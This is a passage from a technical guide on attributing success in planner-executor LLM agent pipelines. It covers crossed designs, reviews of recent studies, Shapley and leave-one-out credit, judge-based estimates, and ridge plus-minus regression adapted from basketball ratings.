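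The Gemini results look a lot like the invented table, with a large interaction. The planner effect is 7 points larger than the executor effect, but the standard error of that difference is about 5 points, so it could be due to chance. (This treats the paper's error margins as standard errors, following its text, although a figure caption calls them standard deviations.) With DeepSeek, the choice of planner made almost no difference. The evidence for the general conclusion therefore comes mostly from the GPT models.

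Dong and colleagues also left out the pairings that would most directly test their claim that even stronger executors can't offset a weak planner. For example, GPT-5-nano never planned for GPT-5. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro executed only their own plans, and Claude Opus 4.1 was never an executor. No Claude pairing combined a weaker planner with a stronger executor. The only complete set of four Claude pairings crossed two planners, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4, with two executors, Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 3.7. In that set, planning with Opus 4.1 instead of Sonnet 4 lowered the success rate by 1.8 points on average, executing with Sonnet 4 instead of Sonnet 3.7 raised it by 3.0, and the interaction was about −5. Both planners are strong, so this set doesn't show how much a weak planner would lower the success rate.

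The experiments also never paired a planner from one model family with an executor from another. Claude pairings succeeded in 77% to 85% of runs and Gemini pairings in 30% to 69%, but the data can't show whether Claude's advantage came from planning, execution, or a planner and executor that write in the same style. All of these models are also much less capable than those of late 2026.

A separate experiment on memory, meaning access to the earlier steps of the same run, has a similar gap. Across nine pairings, giving the planner memory raised the success rate by an average of 19 points, and giving it to the executor as well added only about one more. Dong and colleagues conclude that the executor's memory doesn't matter, but they never tested memory for the executor alone. In both pairings with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the planner, also giving the executor memory added about 10 points.

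### Where the planner mattered more

*Think Big, Search Small* (Cai, Zhao and Li, 2026) studies systems that answer questions by searching Wikipedia in several steps. A planner model splits the question into smaller ones, other models search for the answers, and a separate model writes the final answer. This last model is the same in every test, so a planner can't look good just because it writes better answers.

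With the small model Qwen3-1.7B as both planner and executor, 27.9% of answers were exactly correct. Replacing the planner with DeepSeek-V4-Flash raised the share to 39.2%, and then replacing the executor as well raised it only to 41.8%. The correct answer to one question was an earl's paternal grandmother. The small planner's instructions were to find his mother instead of his father, and the executor followed them correctly and therefore found the wrong person.

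Upgrading the planner gained 11.3 points and upgrading the executor gained 2.6, but the researchers tested the executor upgrade only with the strong planner. They did not test the small planner with DeepSeek as its executor. By the rule about mixed pairings, the planner matters more on average unless that pairing would score above 39.2%, which seems unlikely.

How much more the planner matters depends on the models compared. Cai and colleagues also ran systems with the same model in both roles, which completes four sets of four planner-executor pairs. In each row below, the planner is either one Qwen3 model or DeepSeek, and the executor is either Qwen3-1.7B or that same Qwen3 model. The effects are in percentage points.

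| Qwen3 model | Effect of upgrading the planner to DeepSeek | Effect of upgrading the executor from Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| 4B | 11.9 | 0.1 |
| 8B | 9.5 | 2.0 |
| 14B | 5.5 | 2.9 |
| 32B | 4.4 | 2.1 |

The planner effect is larger than the executor effect in every set, but only about twice as large in the last two. This is partly because the planner upgrade gets smaller and the executor upgrade gets larger as the Qwen3 model gets bigger.

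Training the executor helped as much as enlarging it. A version of Qwen3-1.7B trained on selected search records scored 41.8% as the executor, the same as DeepSeek. These results therefore better support the claim that the executor's size matters little than the claim that the executor matters little.

Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, found a negative interaction between orchestrator reasoning and executor size on GAIA. They tested an 8-billion-parameter orchestrator with and without lengthy reasoning before it acted. Without the reasoning, enlarging the executors from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters raised accuracy from 7.9% to 13.3%. With it, the same enlargement raised accuracy from 23.0% to 23.6%.

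The paper takes this to mean that a good planner makes up for weak executors. That may well be true, but the interaction is only −4.8 points. The scores are consistent with a test set of 165 questions, on which the gap between 23.0% and 23.6% is a single question. If the runs were independent, the standard error of the interaction would be about 6 points. The evidence that reasoning in the orchestrator helps is much stronger than the evidence that executor size stops mattering once it does.

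### Where the executor mattered more

Zambrano and colleagues crossed three planners with three executors on their 158 hard web tasks. The success rates below are their achievement rates multiplied by their consistency scores, then averaged over the four plan formats.

| Planner | GPT-4.1-mini executor | Qwen 2.5-VL executor | Gemini 2.5 Flash executor | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 2.3% | 2.1% | 4.2% | 2.9% |
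| Qwen 2.5-VL | 2.2% | 2.7% | 4.1% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.4% | 1.6% | 4.1% | 2.7% |
| Average | 2.3% | 2.2% | 4.1% | |

Changing the planner moved the average success rate by at most 0.3 points, while using Gemini as the executor nearly doubled it. Zambrano and colleagues suggest that Gemini may be better at carrying out actions and GPT-4.1-mini better at planning. The averages support the claim about Gemini but not the one about GPT-4.1-mini. The planner in this static pipeline receives only the first screenshot, which may be why changing the planner made so little difference.

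The executor mattered even more in a robotics study. *LogLook* (Jiang, Tong and Bing, 2026) used GPT-6 Astra to plan 16 kinds of tabletop task for a simulated robot arm, such as moving a cube a set number of times. With a learned model controlling the arm, 81.9% of 800 attempts succeeded. Replacing GPT-6 Astra's instructions with correct ones from the simulator raised this only to 82.2%. With GPT-6 Astra still planning but a conventional motion-planning program controlling the arm, 93.5% of attempts succeeded.

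The planner's commands and its notes about the tasks changed along with the executor, so that swap doesn't isolate the executor's effect. The effect also varied widely by task. Success rose from 12% to 92% on inserting a peg but fell from 100% to 80% on swinging a cube between targets. A single executor effect hides such differences, so the mixed-effects model includes the term *v*ⱼₖ.

The same study shows how a weak executor can hide a difference between planners. It compared two versions of the planner that differed only in how they remembered earlier steps. With the learned controller, each version succeeded in 104 of 128 attempts. Their outcomes differed on 14 attempts, 12 of them because of the controller's mistakes. With the motion-planning program, the totals were still close, at 237 and 234 successes in 256 attempts. But excluding the program's own failures, one version failed 4 times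 and the other 12. Evaluators comparing planners should therefore use the most reliable executor available and record why each run failed.

These studies don't show which role matters more in general, partly because each measured effect depends on the specific planners or executors compared. Cai and colleagues compared a very small planner with a much larger one, while Zambrano and colleagues compared three planners that may have been about equally good. The tasks also differ, since correctly splitting a question about family relationships is most of the work of answering it, whereas a robot with the right instruction still has to grasp the peg.

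### Whether to have a separate planner at all

A crossed design can also include "no planner" as an option. The comparison then has to account for compute, because a pipeline with a planner makes more model calls and might do better for that reason alone.

In *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent*, Dylan, Brennan and colleagues (2026) compared a single agent with a team of a planner, an executor and a critic that comments when the executor gets stuck. Qwen2.5-7B filled every role. An automatic search improved both systems' prompts, using about the same number of model calls for each. With these prompts, the team succeeded on 76.9% of 134 ALFWorld tasks and the single agent on 75.4%.

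The team solved nine tasks that the single agent failed, and the single agent solved seven that the team failed. If the systems were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur 80% of the time (*p* = 0.80). On WebShop, a simulated online store, the team scored 0.185 and the single agent 0.245, a difference that could also be due to chance.

The team and the single agent used equal compute only while the search was improving the prompts. In the final test, the team made 32.2 calls per ALFWorld task and the single agent made 18.0. The team used 1.8 times as many calls for no clear gain, which strengthens the case against it. But the test was too small to rule out a useful benefit, since the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −4 to +7 points.

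Dylan and colleagues also attribute all of the improvement to the executor, but the evidence for this is weaker. The success rate was 73.1% when the search improved only the executor's prompt and 72.4%, or one task fewer, when it improved only the planner's. The 73.1% result also came from nearly the same procedure as the single agent's 75.4%. Two searches for a good executor prompt thus differed by three tasks, which is more than the two-task difference between the team and the single agent.

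The search never found a planner prompt worth keeping, and the default planner's advice changed the executor's next action only 14% of the time. A 7-billion-parameter model that advises a copy of itself may have little to add. Every role used the same model, so the experiment can't show what a stronger planner would contribute. To test that, an evaluator could add a stronger planner to the crossed design, along with a single agent that has the same budget for each task.

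## Dividing credit with Shapley values

In the crossed experiment, the planner's share of the improvement depends on which component the developer replaces first. The Shapley value gives each component a single figure by averaging its contribution over every order in which the components could be replaced. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players, and researchers now use it to divide credit for a pipeline's success among its agents.

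### How to calculate it

A coalition is a set of components that are present while the others are absent. A value function *v* assigns a number to each coalition, here the pipeline's success rate. In the crossed experiment, a component counts as present if the better version is in place and as absent if the reference version is. The four success rates are then the values of the four coalitions:

*v*(neither) = 0.30, *v*(planner) = 0.50, *v*(executor) = 0.40, *v*(both) = 0.80.

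With *n* components, the Shapley value of component *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ],

where the sum covers every coalition *S* that doesn't include *i*, and |*S*| is the number of components in it. The second bracket is what *i* adds to that coalition. The first is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*.

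Two components can join in two orders. The planner adds 0.20 if it joins first and 0.40 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.30. The executor adds 0.10 if it joins first and 0.30 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is 0.20. The two values sum to 0.50, the gap between the reference pairing and the best pairing.

Shapley proved that only this formula meets four conditions:

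- The shares add up to the total gain.
- Two components that add the same amount to every coalition get equal shares.
- A component that adds nothing to any coalition gets nothing.
- If the evaluator adds the scores from two tasks together, each component's share of the sum is the sum of its shares in the two tasks.

### Why leave-one-out scores don't add up

Leave-one-out is a simpler method in which the evaluator removes one component from the full system and records the drop in score. Here the planner gets credit for 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40 and the executor for 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30. These add up to 0.70, which is 0.20 more than the real gain of 0.50. The excess equals the interaction, the part of the gain that needs both components, because leave-one-out counts it twice.

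Starting from the reference pairing and upgrading one component at a time has the opposite problem, because the scores of 0.20 and 0.10 leave out the interaction. If the interaction were negative, the first method's scores would add up to less than the total and the second's would add up to more. An evaluator who reports single-component changes should therefore say which system they started from.

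In a pipeline with one planner and one executor, the Shapley value splits the interaction equally between them. Each component's value always equals its average effect from the crossed design, so an evaluator learns nothing new by calculating it.

### What it adds with three or more components

Suppose a pipeline has a planner and two executors, A and B, either of which can look up company reports. The pipeline succeeds in 60% of runs when the planner and at least one executor are present, and in none otherwise.

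| Component | Leave-one-out | Average effect | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Executor A | 0 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Executor B | 0 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Total | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

Leave-one-out makes both executors look useless because each can replace the other, but removing both would leave a pipeline that never succeeds. The leave-one-out scores add up to the correct total here only by coincidence. The average effect gives every combination of the other components the same weight, and its total is too high. The Shapley value avoids both problems.

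However, the split depends on how the evaluator counts the components. If A and B count as a single executor, the planner and the executor get 0.30 each. Counting them separately raises the planner's share to 0.40, although nothing in the pipeline has changed. A planner with ten subagents could therefore look more important than one with two. A variant called the Owen value divides the total first among groups and then within each group. With A and B as a group, it gives the planner 0.30 and each executor 0.15.

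### What it costs

Each additional component doubles the number of coalitions. A planner with five executors has 64 coalitions, while leave-one-out needs seven configurations (the full team and six teams with one agent missing). At 300 runs per configuration, that is 19,200 runs instead of 2,100.

With many components, the evaluator can estimate Shapley values by adding the components one at a time in a random order, recording how much each one contributes, and averaging over many orders. If a planner's contribution varies between orders with a standard deviation of 0.15, then 100 orders give a standard error of 0.015, not counting the randomness of the runs. For ten components, 100 orders could involve up to 612 different coalitions, more than half of the 1,024 possible. For 20 components, the maximum is 1,742 out of more than a million, so sampling is mainly useful for large teams.

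Knowing how the agents are connected can also reduce the computation. *HiveMind* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies a stock-trading team in which three analysts read the market, three more agents turn the analyses into bullish, bearish and neutral outlooks, and a trader decides. A coalition can trade only if it includes the trader, at least one analyst and at least one outlook agent. That leaves 49 of the 128 coalitions to evaluate, and *HiveMind* sets the value of the rest to zero. It also stores each agent's output and reuses it whenever the agent would receive the same input again. Together, these shortcuts reduce the number of model calls from 448 to 73. Reusing outputs assumes that a model always gives the same output for the same input, but hosted models may not.

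### What "absent" means

The formula doesn't specify what it means for a component to be absent, and this choice can affect the result more than the formula does. Suppose "absent" means removed. Without a planner the executor receives no instructions, and without an executor the plan is never carried out, so every coalition except the full team scores zero. If the full team succeeds in 80% of runs, the planner and the executor get 0.40 each, however good or bad either one is, because the team can't succeed without both.

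The trading team has the same problem. If all 49 working coalitions traded equally well, the formula would give the trader 64% of the credit and the other six agents about 6% each. In a falling market, the trader could get most of the blame instead, because a team that can't trade scores zero and one that trades badly scores below zero.

Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agents That Matter*, compare four meanings of "absent".

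| Meaning | What the evaluator runs | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | The team without the agent | Whether the team can do without it |
| Imagined away | Nothing; a judge predicts the result | The judge's guess about removal |
| Replaced | Another model in the same role | How much the choice of model matters |
| Improved | The same model with a better prompt | How much a new prompt would gain |

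They tested all four on PlanCraft (crafting items in Minecraft), WorkBench (office tasks), BrowseComp-Plus (research in a fixed set of documents) and LiveCodeBench (programming problems). Each team had four or five workers, arranged in one of four ways: working independently, sharing findings as equals, working under an orchestrator, or working under an orchestrator while also sharing findings with each other. All agents used GPT-5.4, and each configuration ran three times on 100 tasks.

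In every system with an orchestrator, removing it did more damage than removing any worker. The Shapley value of its removal was a loss of 16 to 34 percentage points. But replacing its model with GPT-OSS-120B, a weaker open-weight model, mostly had little effect, from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 3.

Using a third model might have changed the result, since the ranking of agents varied across five substitute models in a separate test on PlanCraft. The smallest, Llama-3.2-3B, did almost nothing useful, so replacing an agent with it was much like removing the agent. An evaluator deciding whether to change the planner's model should therefore use the model they would switch to as the substitute.

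Another option is to have an absent agent stay silent or to replace it with a fixed baseline model, as *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (Yang, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) proposes. To save work, the pipeline would replay the original log up to the absent agent's first turn. This would save the least for planners, since they usually act first. The paper is theoretical and reports no experiments.

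### When a judge imagines the removal

Asking a judge how the team would have done without an agent is much cheaper than removing the agent and running the team again. On PlanCraft, one pass through all the coalitions cost $27 with a judge and $705 with real removal.

The judges' predictions on PlanCraft were wrong in 30–52% of cases, mostly by predicting success when the run failed. Lu and colleagues also compared predicted and actual success rates using *R*², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions only as accurate as assigning every coalition the average rate. For PlanCraft teams with an orchestrator and no communication between workers, *R*² ranged from −12 to −39 across four judge models.

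The judges were better at ranking those coalitions, with rank correlations of 0.67 to 0.80, close to the 0.76 to 0.86 that the researchers got by repeating the real removals. But when the workers could also talk to each other, the correlation was between −0.08 and 0.14. On BrowseComp-Plus with independent workers, it was about −0.75, so the judges ranked the coalitions in roughly reverse order. They did well on LiveCodeBench with independent workers, where only the Coder agent could write the program and any coalition without the Coder was bound to fail.

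A stronger judge didn't solve the problem. On PlanCraft, GPT-5.4 was usually less accurate than the smaller GPT-5-mini. The judges also tended to exaggerate the orchestrator's importance, so someone who relies on a judge is likely to overstate the planner's role. In the BrowseComp-Plus teams with an orchestrator, the judges gave nearly all the credit to one agent, while the credit measured by actually removing agents was spread more widely.

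### When leave-one-out is good enough

Leave-one-out usually ranked the agents in much the same order as the Shapley value did. The average rank correlation was between 0.66 and 0.82, depending on how "absent" was defined. Leave-one-out also used 2.2 to 11.9 times fewer tokens and cost 2.2 to 8.3 times less.

Lu and colleagues also changed agents in the order each ranking suggested and averaged the success rate as more agents changed. The average for leave-one-out was only 0.004 lower than for the Shapley value, and a typical average was 0.38. This test makes rankings look more alike than they are, because every ranking starts with the unchanged team and ends with every agent changed. A random ranking would have been a useful comparison.

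Some of the agreement also comes from agents that are obviously essential, such as an orchestrator or the Coder. When the researchers kept the essential agent in place and recalculated the Shapley values, the correlation for the other agents fell by an average of 0.11. A developer already knows that a pipeline can't run without its only coding agent, so the ranking of the other agents is what matters.

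Leave-one-out did worst when agents were redundant, as in the invented example with executors A and B. Two of the five WorkBench agents had identical roles and tools, for customer records and email, and the second added nothing to the full team. Leave-one-out scored most agents near zero, while the Shapley value also counted what agents did in smaller teams. Without an orchestrator to coordinate the workers, the rank correlation between the two methods was 0.50 for independent workers and 0.10 for workers that shared findings.

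A developer can check for this by running only one more configuration. If several executors have similar tools and leave-one-out scores near zero, the developer can remove them together. A large drop in performance would show that the team needs at least one of them.

### Matching the score to the repair

Xia and colleagues use removal scores to decide which agent's prompt to rewrite, although a low score doesn't mean that an agent would benefit from a better prompt. After every five trading days, their system calculates each agent's Shapley value and rewrites the prompt of the agent with the lowest one. The system earned more with this procedure than without it in all eight tests, which covered four technology stocks in a rising and a falling market. With Meta's shares in the rising market, for example, it returned 13.7% instead of 4.4%. But the researchers didn't try rewriting the prompt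 of a randomly chosen agent, so the gains could come from rewriting any agent's prompt rather than from choosing the right agent.

Lu and colleagues compared ways to choose which one agent's prompt to improve. Choosing by removal scores gave an average success rate of 44.2%. Testing each new prompt on its own in the original team gave 48.0% and used 12% fewer tokens. Calculating full Shapley values for the new prompts raised the rate only to 49.1% and used almost five times as many tokens as testing them one at a time.

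The Coder shows why the two kinds of score differ. Removing it from teams without an orchestrator lowered their scores by more than 60 points, but giving it a better prompt raised them by only 2 or 3. The teams needed the Coder, but it already did its job about as well as a prompt could make it. The same may be true of a planner with a high removal score, and if so, working on its prompt would waste effort.

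The ranking can also change with the outcome being measured. Lu and colleagues found that the agents in a medical team ranked in nearly opposite order for diagnostic accuracy and for performance on ethics questions. Replacing the specialist's model slightly lowered accuracy but raised the ethics score by 6 points. The tests had only 100 diagnostic and 200 ethics questions, so small differences between agents could be due to chance.

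### CapaBench: replacing one module at a time

*Who's the MVP?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, early 2025) was early to apply Shapley values to language-model agents. Its benchmark, CapaBench, uses models that are now old. It divides a single agent into four modules, one each for planning, reasoning about the situation, acting and reflecting on failures. All four start with Llama-3 8B as the reference model. The evaluator then substitutes a test model for Llama in every possible combination of modules, which gives 2⁴ = 16 configurations.

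For Claude 3.5 Sonnet on theorem proving, the Shapley values were 0.012 for planning, 0.057 for reasoning, 0.660 for action and 0.069 for reflection. They add up to 0.798, which matches the rise in success from 5.5% to 85.3%. The value of 0.012 means that Claude's plans raised success by about one percentage point more than Llama's did, not that planning was useless. Llama's plans may already have been good enough, or the action module may have been able to write a proof without much of a plan. Testing a configuration with no plan at all would help to tell these apart.

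The kind of task also made a large difference. For Claude on operating-system tasks, reasoning scored 0.458, while planning and action each scored less than 0.08. The researchers attribute this to the agent learning most of what it needs during these tasks, which leaves less to plan in advance.

The researchers tested how much the reference model matters by repeating the robot tasks with GPT-3.5 Turbo in place of Llama and checking whether each pair of test models stayed in the same order. The order held for 72% of pairs in planning, 92% in reasoning, 86% in action and 58% in reflection. Two unrelated rankings would agree on about half of all pairs, so the ranking of planners depends considerably on the reference. The paper describes the method as robust and gives an overall rate of 85%, but the four rates average 77%.

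The researchers also built agents by choosing the model with the highest Shapley value for each module. These mixed agents beat the best single model on four of the seven kinds of task and equalled it on two. In mathematics, the mixed agent solved 83.8% of problems, while Qwen2.5-32B alone solved 86.6%. The Shapley values came from experiments that combined each test model only with the reference model, so they don't measure how well one test model's plans suit another test model's actions. Measuring that requires a crossed design that includes those pairings.

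### Shapley values from a single log

All the methods so far except the judge require reruns. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Jiang, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) instead calculates Shapley values from the log of one run. For each part of the final answer that earns points, a language model traces back through the messages to find the agents that supplied, rewrote or combined the information. It then identifies the smallest sets of agents whose contributions would have been enough to produce that part.

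Suppose the final answer names the German firm, and reaching it required the planner's conversion step plus a revenue figure that executors A and B each found. The planner with A and the planner with B are then both sufficient sets. Shapley's formula gives the planner two-thirds of the points and each executor one-sixth, the same proportions as in the earlier example, but without any reruns. If a third executor had only reworded A's result, it would get nothing, because neither set includes it.

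The researchers compared this method with exact Shapley values for a team of three agents answering 50 medical questions. Its rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.81 with the exact rankings (1 means the same order), compared with 0.58 for leave-one-out and 0.48 for a judge that simply divided the credit. The method used one-seventh as many model calls as the exact calculation. But this was a favorable test, because the agents worked on separate parts of each question and their answers were combined afterwards. A planner whose instructions shape everything the executors do would break the assumptions under which the two values are equal.

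In a harder test on four more complex workflows, the researchers inserted errors into each agent's output and measured how far the final score fell. With medium and strong errors, the average correlation between an agent's Shapley value and the size of the drop was 0.87. In some cases, though, an agent that contributed little content could still ruin the result because the other agents depended on it. This may often be true of planners. A message such as "ask the second executor" adds no content to the answer, but sending the task to the wrong executor can cause the run to fail.

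The method is also less suited to explaining failures. It starts from what the answer contains, so it cannot trace a currency conversion that is missing because nobody requested it. Jiang and colleagues report recurring mistakes with items that deduct points and with requirements that several agents failed together.

### Shapley credit in training

Developers can use credit to train agents as well as to diagnose errors. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) introduces SHARP, which trains one model to act as both planner and workers. Giving every agent the same reward when the final answer is right is the simplest approach, but it also rewards workers who did nothing useful. SHARP adds a reward for valid tool calls and another for each agent's own contribution.

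A worker's contribution is the result of the run minus the result with that worker masked out. Although the paper describes this as based on the Shapley value, it is leave-one-out. The planner's contribution comes from the workers' scores:

planner's credit = λ × average of max(worker's credit, 0),

where λ is a constant. Suppose a run with three workers succeeds, and masking out one of them would make the answer wrong, while masking out either of the others would change nothing. The workers' credits are then 1, 0 and 0, and the planner gets λ/3.

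The planner is therefore never masked out, which avoids the indispensability problem. But the planner also never gets negative credit, even if every subtask it assigned made the answer worse, though it still loses the shared reward when the answer is wrong. And if two workers each find the figure that the answer needs, masking either one alone doesn't change the answer, so both workers and the planner get zero credit for a successful run.

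SHARP still improved results. With Qwen3-8B, it averaged 32.6% on four question-answering benchmarks, compared with 30.8% for the best earlier method. On MuSiQue, one of the four, the score was 47.0% without individual credit, 47.6% with credit for the planner only, 48.0% with credit for the workers only and 50.8% with both. The gain from both is more than twice the sum of the separate gains. The Shapley formula attributes about 1.7 points of that gain to the planner's credit and 2.1 to the workers', so neither role's credit clearly mattered more.

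After training, most subagents had zero credit, while 13.0% had positive credit and 4.4% had negative credit. Masking out any one of the subagents with zero credit made no difference to the outcome, either because that subagent wasn't needed or because another agent had done the same work.

### Whether a fair share is the same as blame

Shapley values divide a total fairly, but someone investigating a failure wants to know what caused it and what would fix it. The two invented replay patterns from earlier show the difference. The players are now the two corrections, and the value of each combination of corrections is the number of successes in 20 replays.

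| | Neither correction | Plan only | Executor only | Both | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either correction is enough | 3 | 17 | 17 | 18 | 7.5 |
| Both corrections are needed | 3 | 4 | 4 | 18 | 7.5 |

The Shapley values are identical, although one repair is enough in the first case and the developer has to make both in the second.

The four conditions also don't include duties, so the planner's share is the same whether or not it was supposed to check the executor's figures. Du and Chen found, however, that changing the standard of duty often changes who is culpable. Yang, Mallick and colleagues use Shapley values only to divide credit for successful runs. For failed runs, their framework identifies the first error and rewards later attempts to repair it. They give failed runs a score of zero, which leaves no credit to divide.

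A defender of the Shapley value can reply that it does rest on causal evidence. If the evaluator actually runs each coalition, every difference in the formula is the measured effect of changing one component. Averaging those effects hides some information but doesn't make the result wrong, and the evaluator can publish the coalition results beside the shares. Some decisions also require dividing the credit. For example, a training algorithm has to give each agent a reward, and counting the interaction twice would reward the agents for more than they achieved together.

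This reply is convincing for training and for summarizing large teams, where the results of 64 coalitions would be too many to read easily. It is less convincing for a developer with one planner and one executor, who can read all four success rates and see what each change would gain.

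## Rating components from logs, as sports analysts rate players

Crossed designs and Shapley values require an evaluator who can decide which components run together. With only logs from ordinary use, an evaluator must work with whatever pairings occurred, and some will be far more common than others. Basketball analysts face the same problem because coaches decide who plays with whom, and the regressions analysts use to rate players can be adapted to pipelines.

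### The trouble with raw plus-minus

A player's plus-minus is the number of points the team scores while the player is on the court, minus the number it concedes. It reflects contributions that ordinary statistics miss, but it also overrates players with excellent teammates.

Rosenbaum (2004), in *Measuring How NBA Players Help Their Teams Win*, corrects for this with adjusted plus-minus, which divides each game into stints, or periods without substitutions. A season has more than 60,000 of them. The regression is

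*D*ᵢ = β₀ + β₁*x*ᵢ₁ + β₂*x*ᵢ₂ + … + error,

where *D*ᵢ is the home team's scoring margin per 100 possessions in stint *i*. The variable *x*ᵢₚ is 1 if player *p* is on the court for the home team, −1 if *p* is on the court for the away team, and 0 otherwise. The coefficient βₚ estimates how much the margin would change if *p* took the place of a reference player and the other nine players stayed the same.

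These ratings are noisy. Kevin Garnett rated highest, at 19.3 points per 100 possessions above average, but the top 20 also included six surprising players whose ratings had standard errors of 4.3 to 6.3 points. Terner and Franks explain in *Modeling Player and Team Performance in Basketball* (2020) that when the same players are usually on the court together, the data contain too little information to separate their contributions.

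### Ridge regression

Sill (2010), in *Improved NBA Adjusted +/- Using Regularization and Out-of-Sample Testing*, reduced the noise with ridge regression, which chooses the ratings *w* that minimize

Σᵢ *p*ᵢ(*t*ᵢ − *w*·*x*ᵢ)² + λ Σₚ *w*ₚ².

Here *t*ᵢ is the margin in stint *i* and *p*ᵢ is the number of possessions. The first sum measures how badly the ratings fit the results. The second is a penalty that pulls every rating towards zero, and λ sets its strength.

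In Bayesian terms, the penalty is equivalent to assuming, before seeing any results, that players' true ratings follow a normal distribution around zero. λ is then the noise variance divided by the variance of that distribution, so the penalty should be stronger when results are noisier or players are more alike. Sill's λ of 2,000 for one season corresponds to a standard deviation of 3.3 points in players' true ratings.

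Sill tested the ratings on NBA games from March and April 2009 that the regressions hadn't used. The error is the root-mean-square difference between predicted and actual winning margins.

| Method | Seasons of data | Error in points |
|---|---|---|
| Same home advantage for every game, players ignored | – | 12.58 |
| Plain adjusted plus-minus | 1 | 12.76 |
| Plain adjusted plus-minus | 3 | 12.01 |
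| Ridge | 1 | 11.54 |
| Ridge | 3 | 11.47 |

With one season of data, the plain ratings predicted games worse than ignoring the players. Ridge did better with one season than the plain method did with three, but it explained only about 16% of the variation in margins. It also moved some players a long way, such as Steve Blake, who rose from the 22nd percentile to the 73rd. Because the ratings depend on λ, the Stanford course notes *STATS 50 Regularized Adjusted Plus Minus* advise analysts to report λ with them.

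### Translating the regression to a pipeline

| Basketball | Planner-executor pipeline |
|---|---|
| Stint | Run |
| Player | Planner or executor |
| Scoring margin | Success (1) or failure (0) |
| Opponents | Difficulty of the task |
| Home advantage | Conditions such as the date or the tool version |

A run has no margin, only a success or a failure, so the logistic version of the regression fits better. Gramacy and colleagues (2013), in *Estimating player contribution in hockey*, use it to model which team scored each goal. For a pipeline it becomes

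ln[*P*/(1 − *P*)] = μ + α(planner) + β(executor) − *d*(task),

where *P* is the probability of success and *d* is the task's difficulty. A run with several executors has a β for each. This is the mixed-effects model from the section on crossed designs without its interaction terms. The difference is in the data, since nobody chose these pairings in order to make a fair comparison.

The log has to show exactly which components took part. The NBA didn't systematically record who was on the court until the late 1990s, so Jacobs (2026) had to reconstruct 2,179 earlier games from video for *Possession-Level Player Impact in the Pre-Play-by-Play NBA Era*. A pipeline log has a similar gap if it lists "planner" without the model and prompt version.

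No published study seems to have used adjusted plus-minus to rate planners and executors, so applying it to them is a proposal. The nearest published work separates a language model from its scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and turns its output into actions. *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) sets the log-odds of success on a coding task equal to the model's ability plus the scaffold's ability minus the task's difficulty. This formula predicted results almost as well as a separate rating for every combination of model and scaffold.

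However, Ge and colleagues excluded agents that use more than one language model. They suggest that a future version could give each group of models a single joint rating, but this would not show whether the planner or the executor was better.

Some evidence also suggests that adjustment improves agent ratings. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) fitted a related statistical model to 29,923 runs from nine benchmarks, covering 54 models and 13 scaffolds. The adjusted ratings had an average rank correlation of 0.79 with model rankings from four other benchmarks, compared with 0.46 for simple average scores, although each comparison involved only 6 to 20 models.

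### A log of 1,000 runs

Suppose a company has two planners, A and B, and two executors, X and Y. Its log contains 1,000 runs on tasks of similar difficulty. The numbers are invented.

| | Executor X | Executor Y | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner A | 400 runs, 0.70 | 100 runs, 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Planner B | 100 runs, 0.65 | 400 runs, 0.50 | 0.53 |
| All runs | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.60 |

The raw gap between the planners is 0.67 − 0.53 = 0.14. But A beats B by only 0.05 when both are paired with X, and by the same amount when both are paired with Y. The adjusted planner gap is 0.05, and the same comparison across the rows gives an executor gap of 0.15.

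The other 0.09 of the raw planner gap comes from the executors. A worked with X in 80% of its runs and B in only 20%, a difference of 0.6, and X is worth 0.15 more than Y, so the executors contribute 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09. The executor gap is really three times the planner gap, although the raw figures (0.18 and 0.14) make the two gaps look close.

The linear regression reproduces these results exactly, with μ = 0.60, planner effects of +0.025 and −0.025, and executor effects of +0.075 and −0.075. In the logistic version, choosing planner A over B multiplies the odds of success by about 1.2, and choosing executor X over Y multiplies them by about 1.9.

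The 95% interval for the planner gap is −0.025 to 0.125, so the planners may be equally good. The interval for the executor gap is 0.075 to 0.225. In an experiment with equal numbers of runs for each pairing, the raw gaps would be fair without adjustment, and only about 640 runs would give the same precision. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) uses such a crossed design to compare models and scaffolds.

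### Why the mixed pairings matter

If we delete the two less common pairings, A with Y and B with X, the remaining 800 runs show only that A with X has a success rate 0.20 higher than B with Y. That difference could come from a planner gap of 0.05 and an executor gap of 0.15, but also from gaps of 0.20 and 0, or 0.30 and −0.10. More runs of the same two pairings would measure the difference more precisely but wouldn't show how to divide it between planner and executor.

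Plain regression has no unique answer here. Some software drops one of the redundant columns, perhaps with only a warning, and if it drops the executor's column, the planner gets credit for the full 0.20. Ridge regression gives a unique answer, which can hide the problem.

| Log | λ | Planner gap | Executor gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four pairings | 0 | 0.050 | 0.150 |
| All four pairings | 23 | 0.052 | 0.142 |
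| All four pairings | 200 | 0.055 | 0.105 |
| Mixed pairings deleted | 0 | no unique answer | no unique answer |
| Mixed pairings deleted | 23 | 0.097 | 0.097 |
| Mixed pairings deleted | 200 | 0.080 | 0.080 |

The noise variance in this log is about 0.23, so λ = 23 corresponds to expecting component effects with a standard deviation of 0.10, and λ = 200 to expecting a standard deviation of about 0.03.

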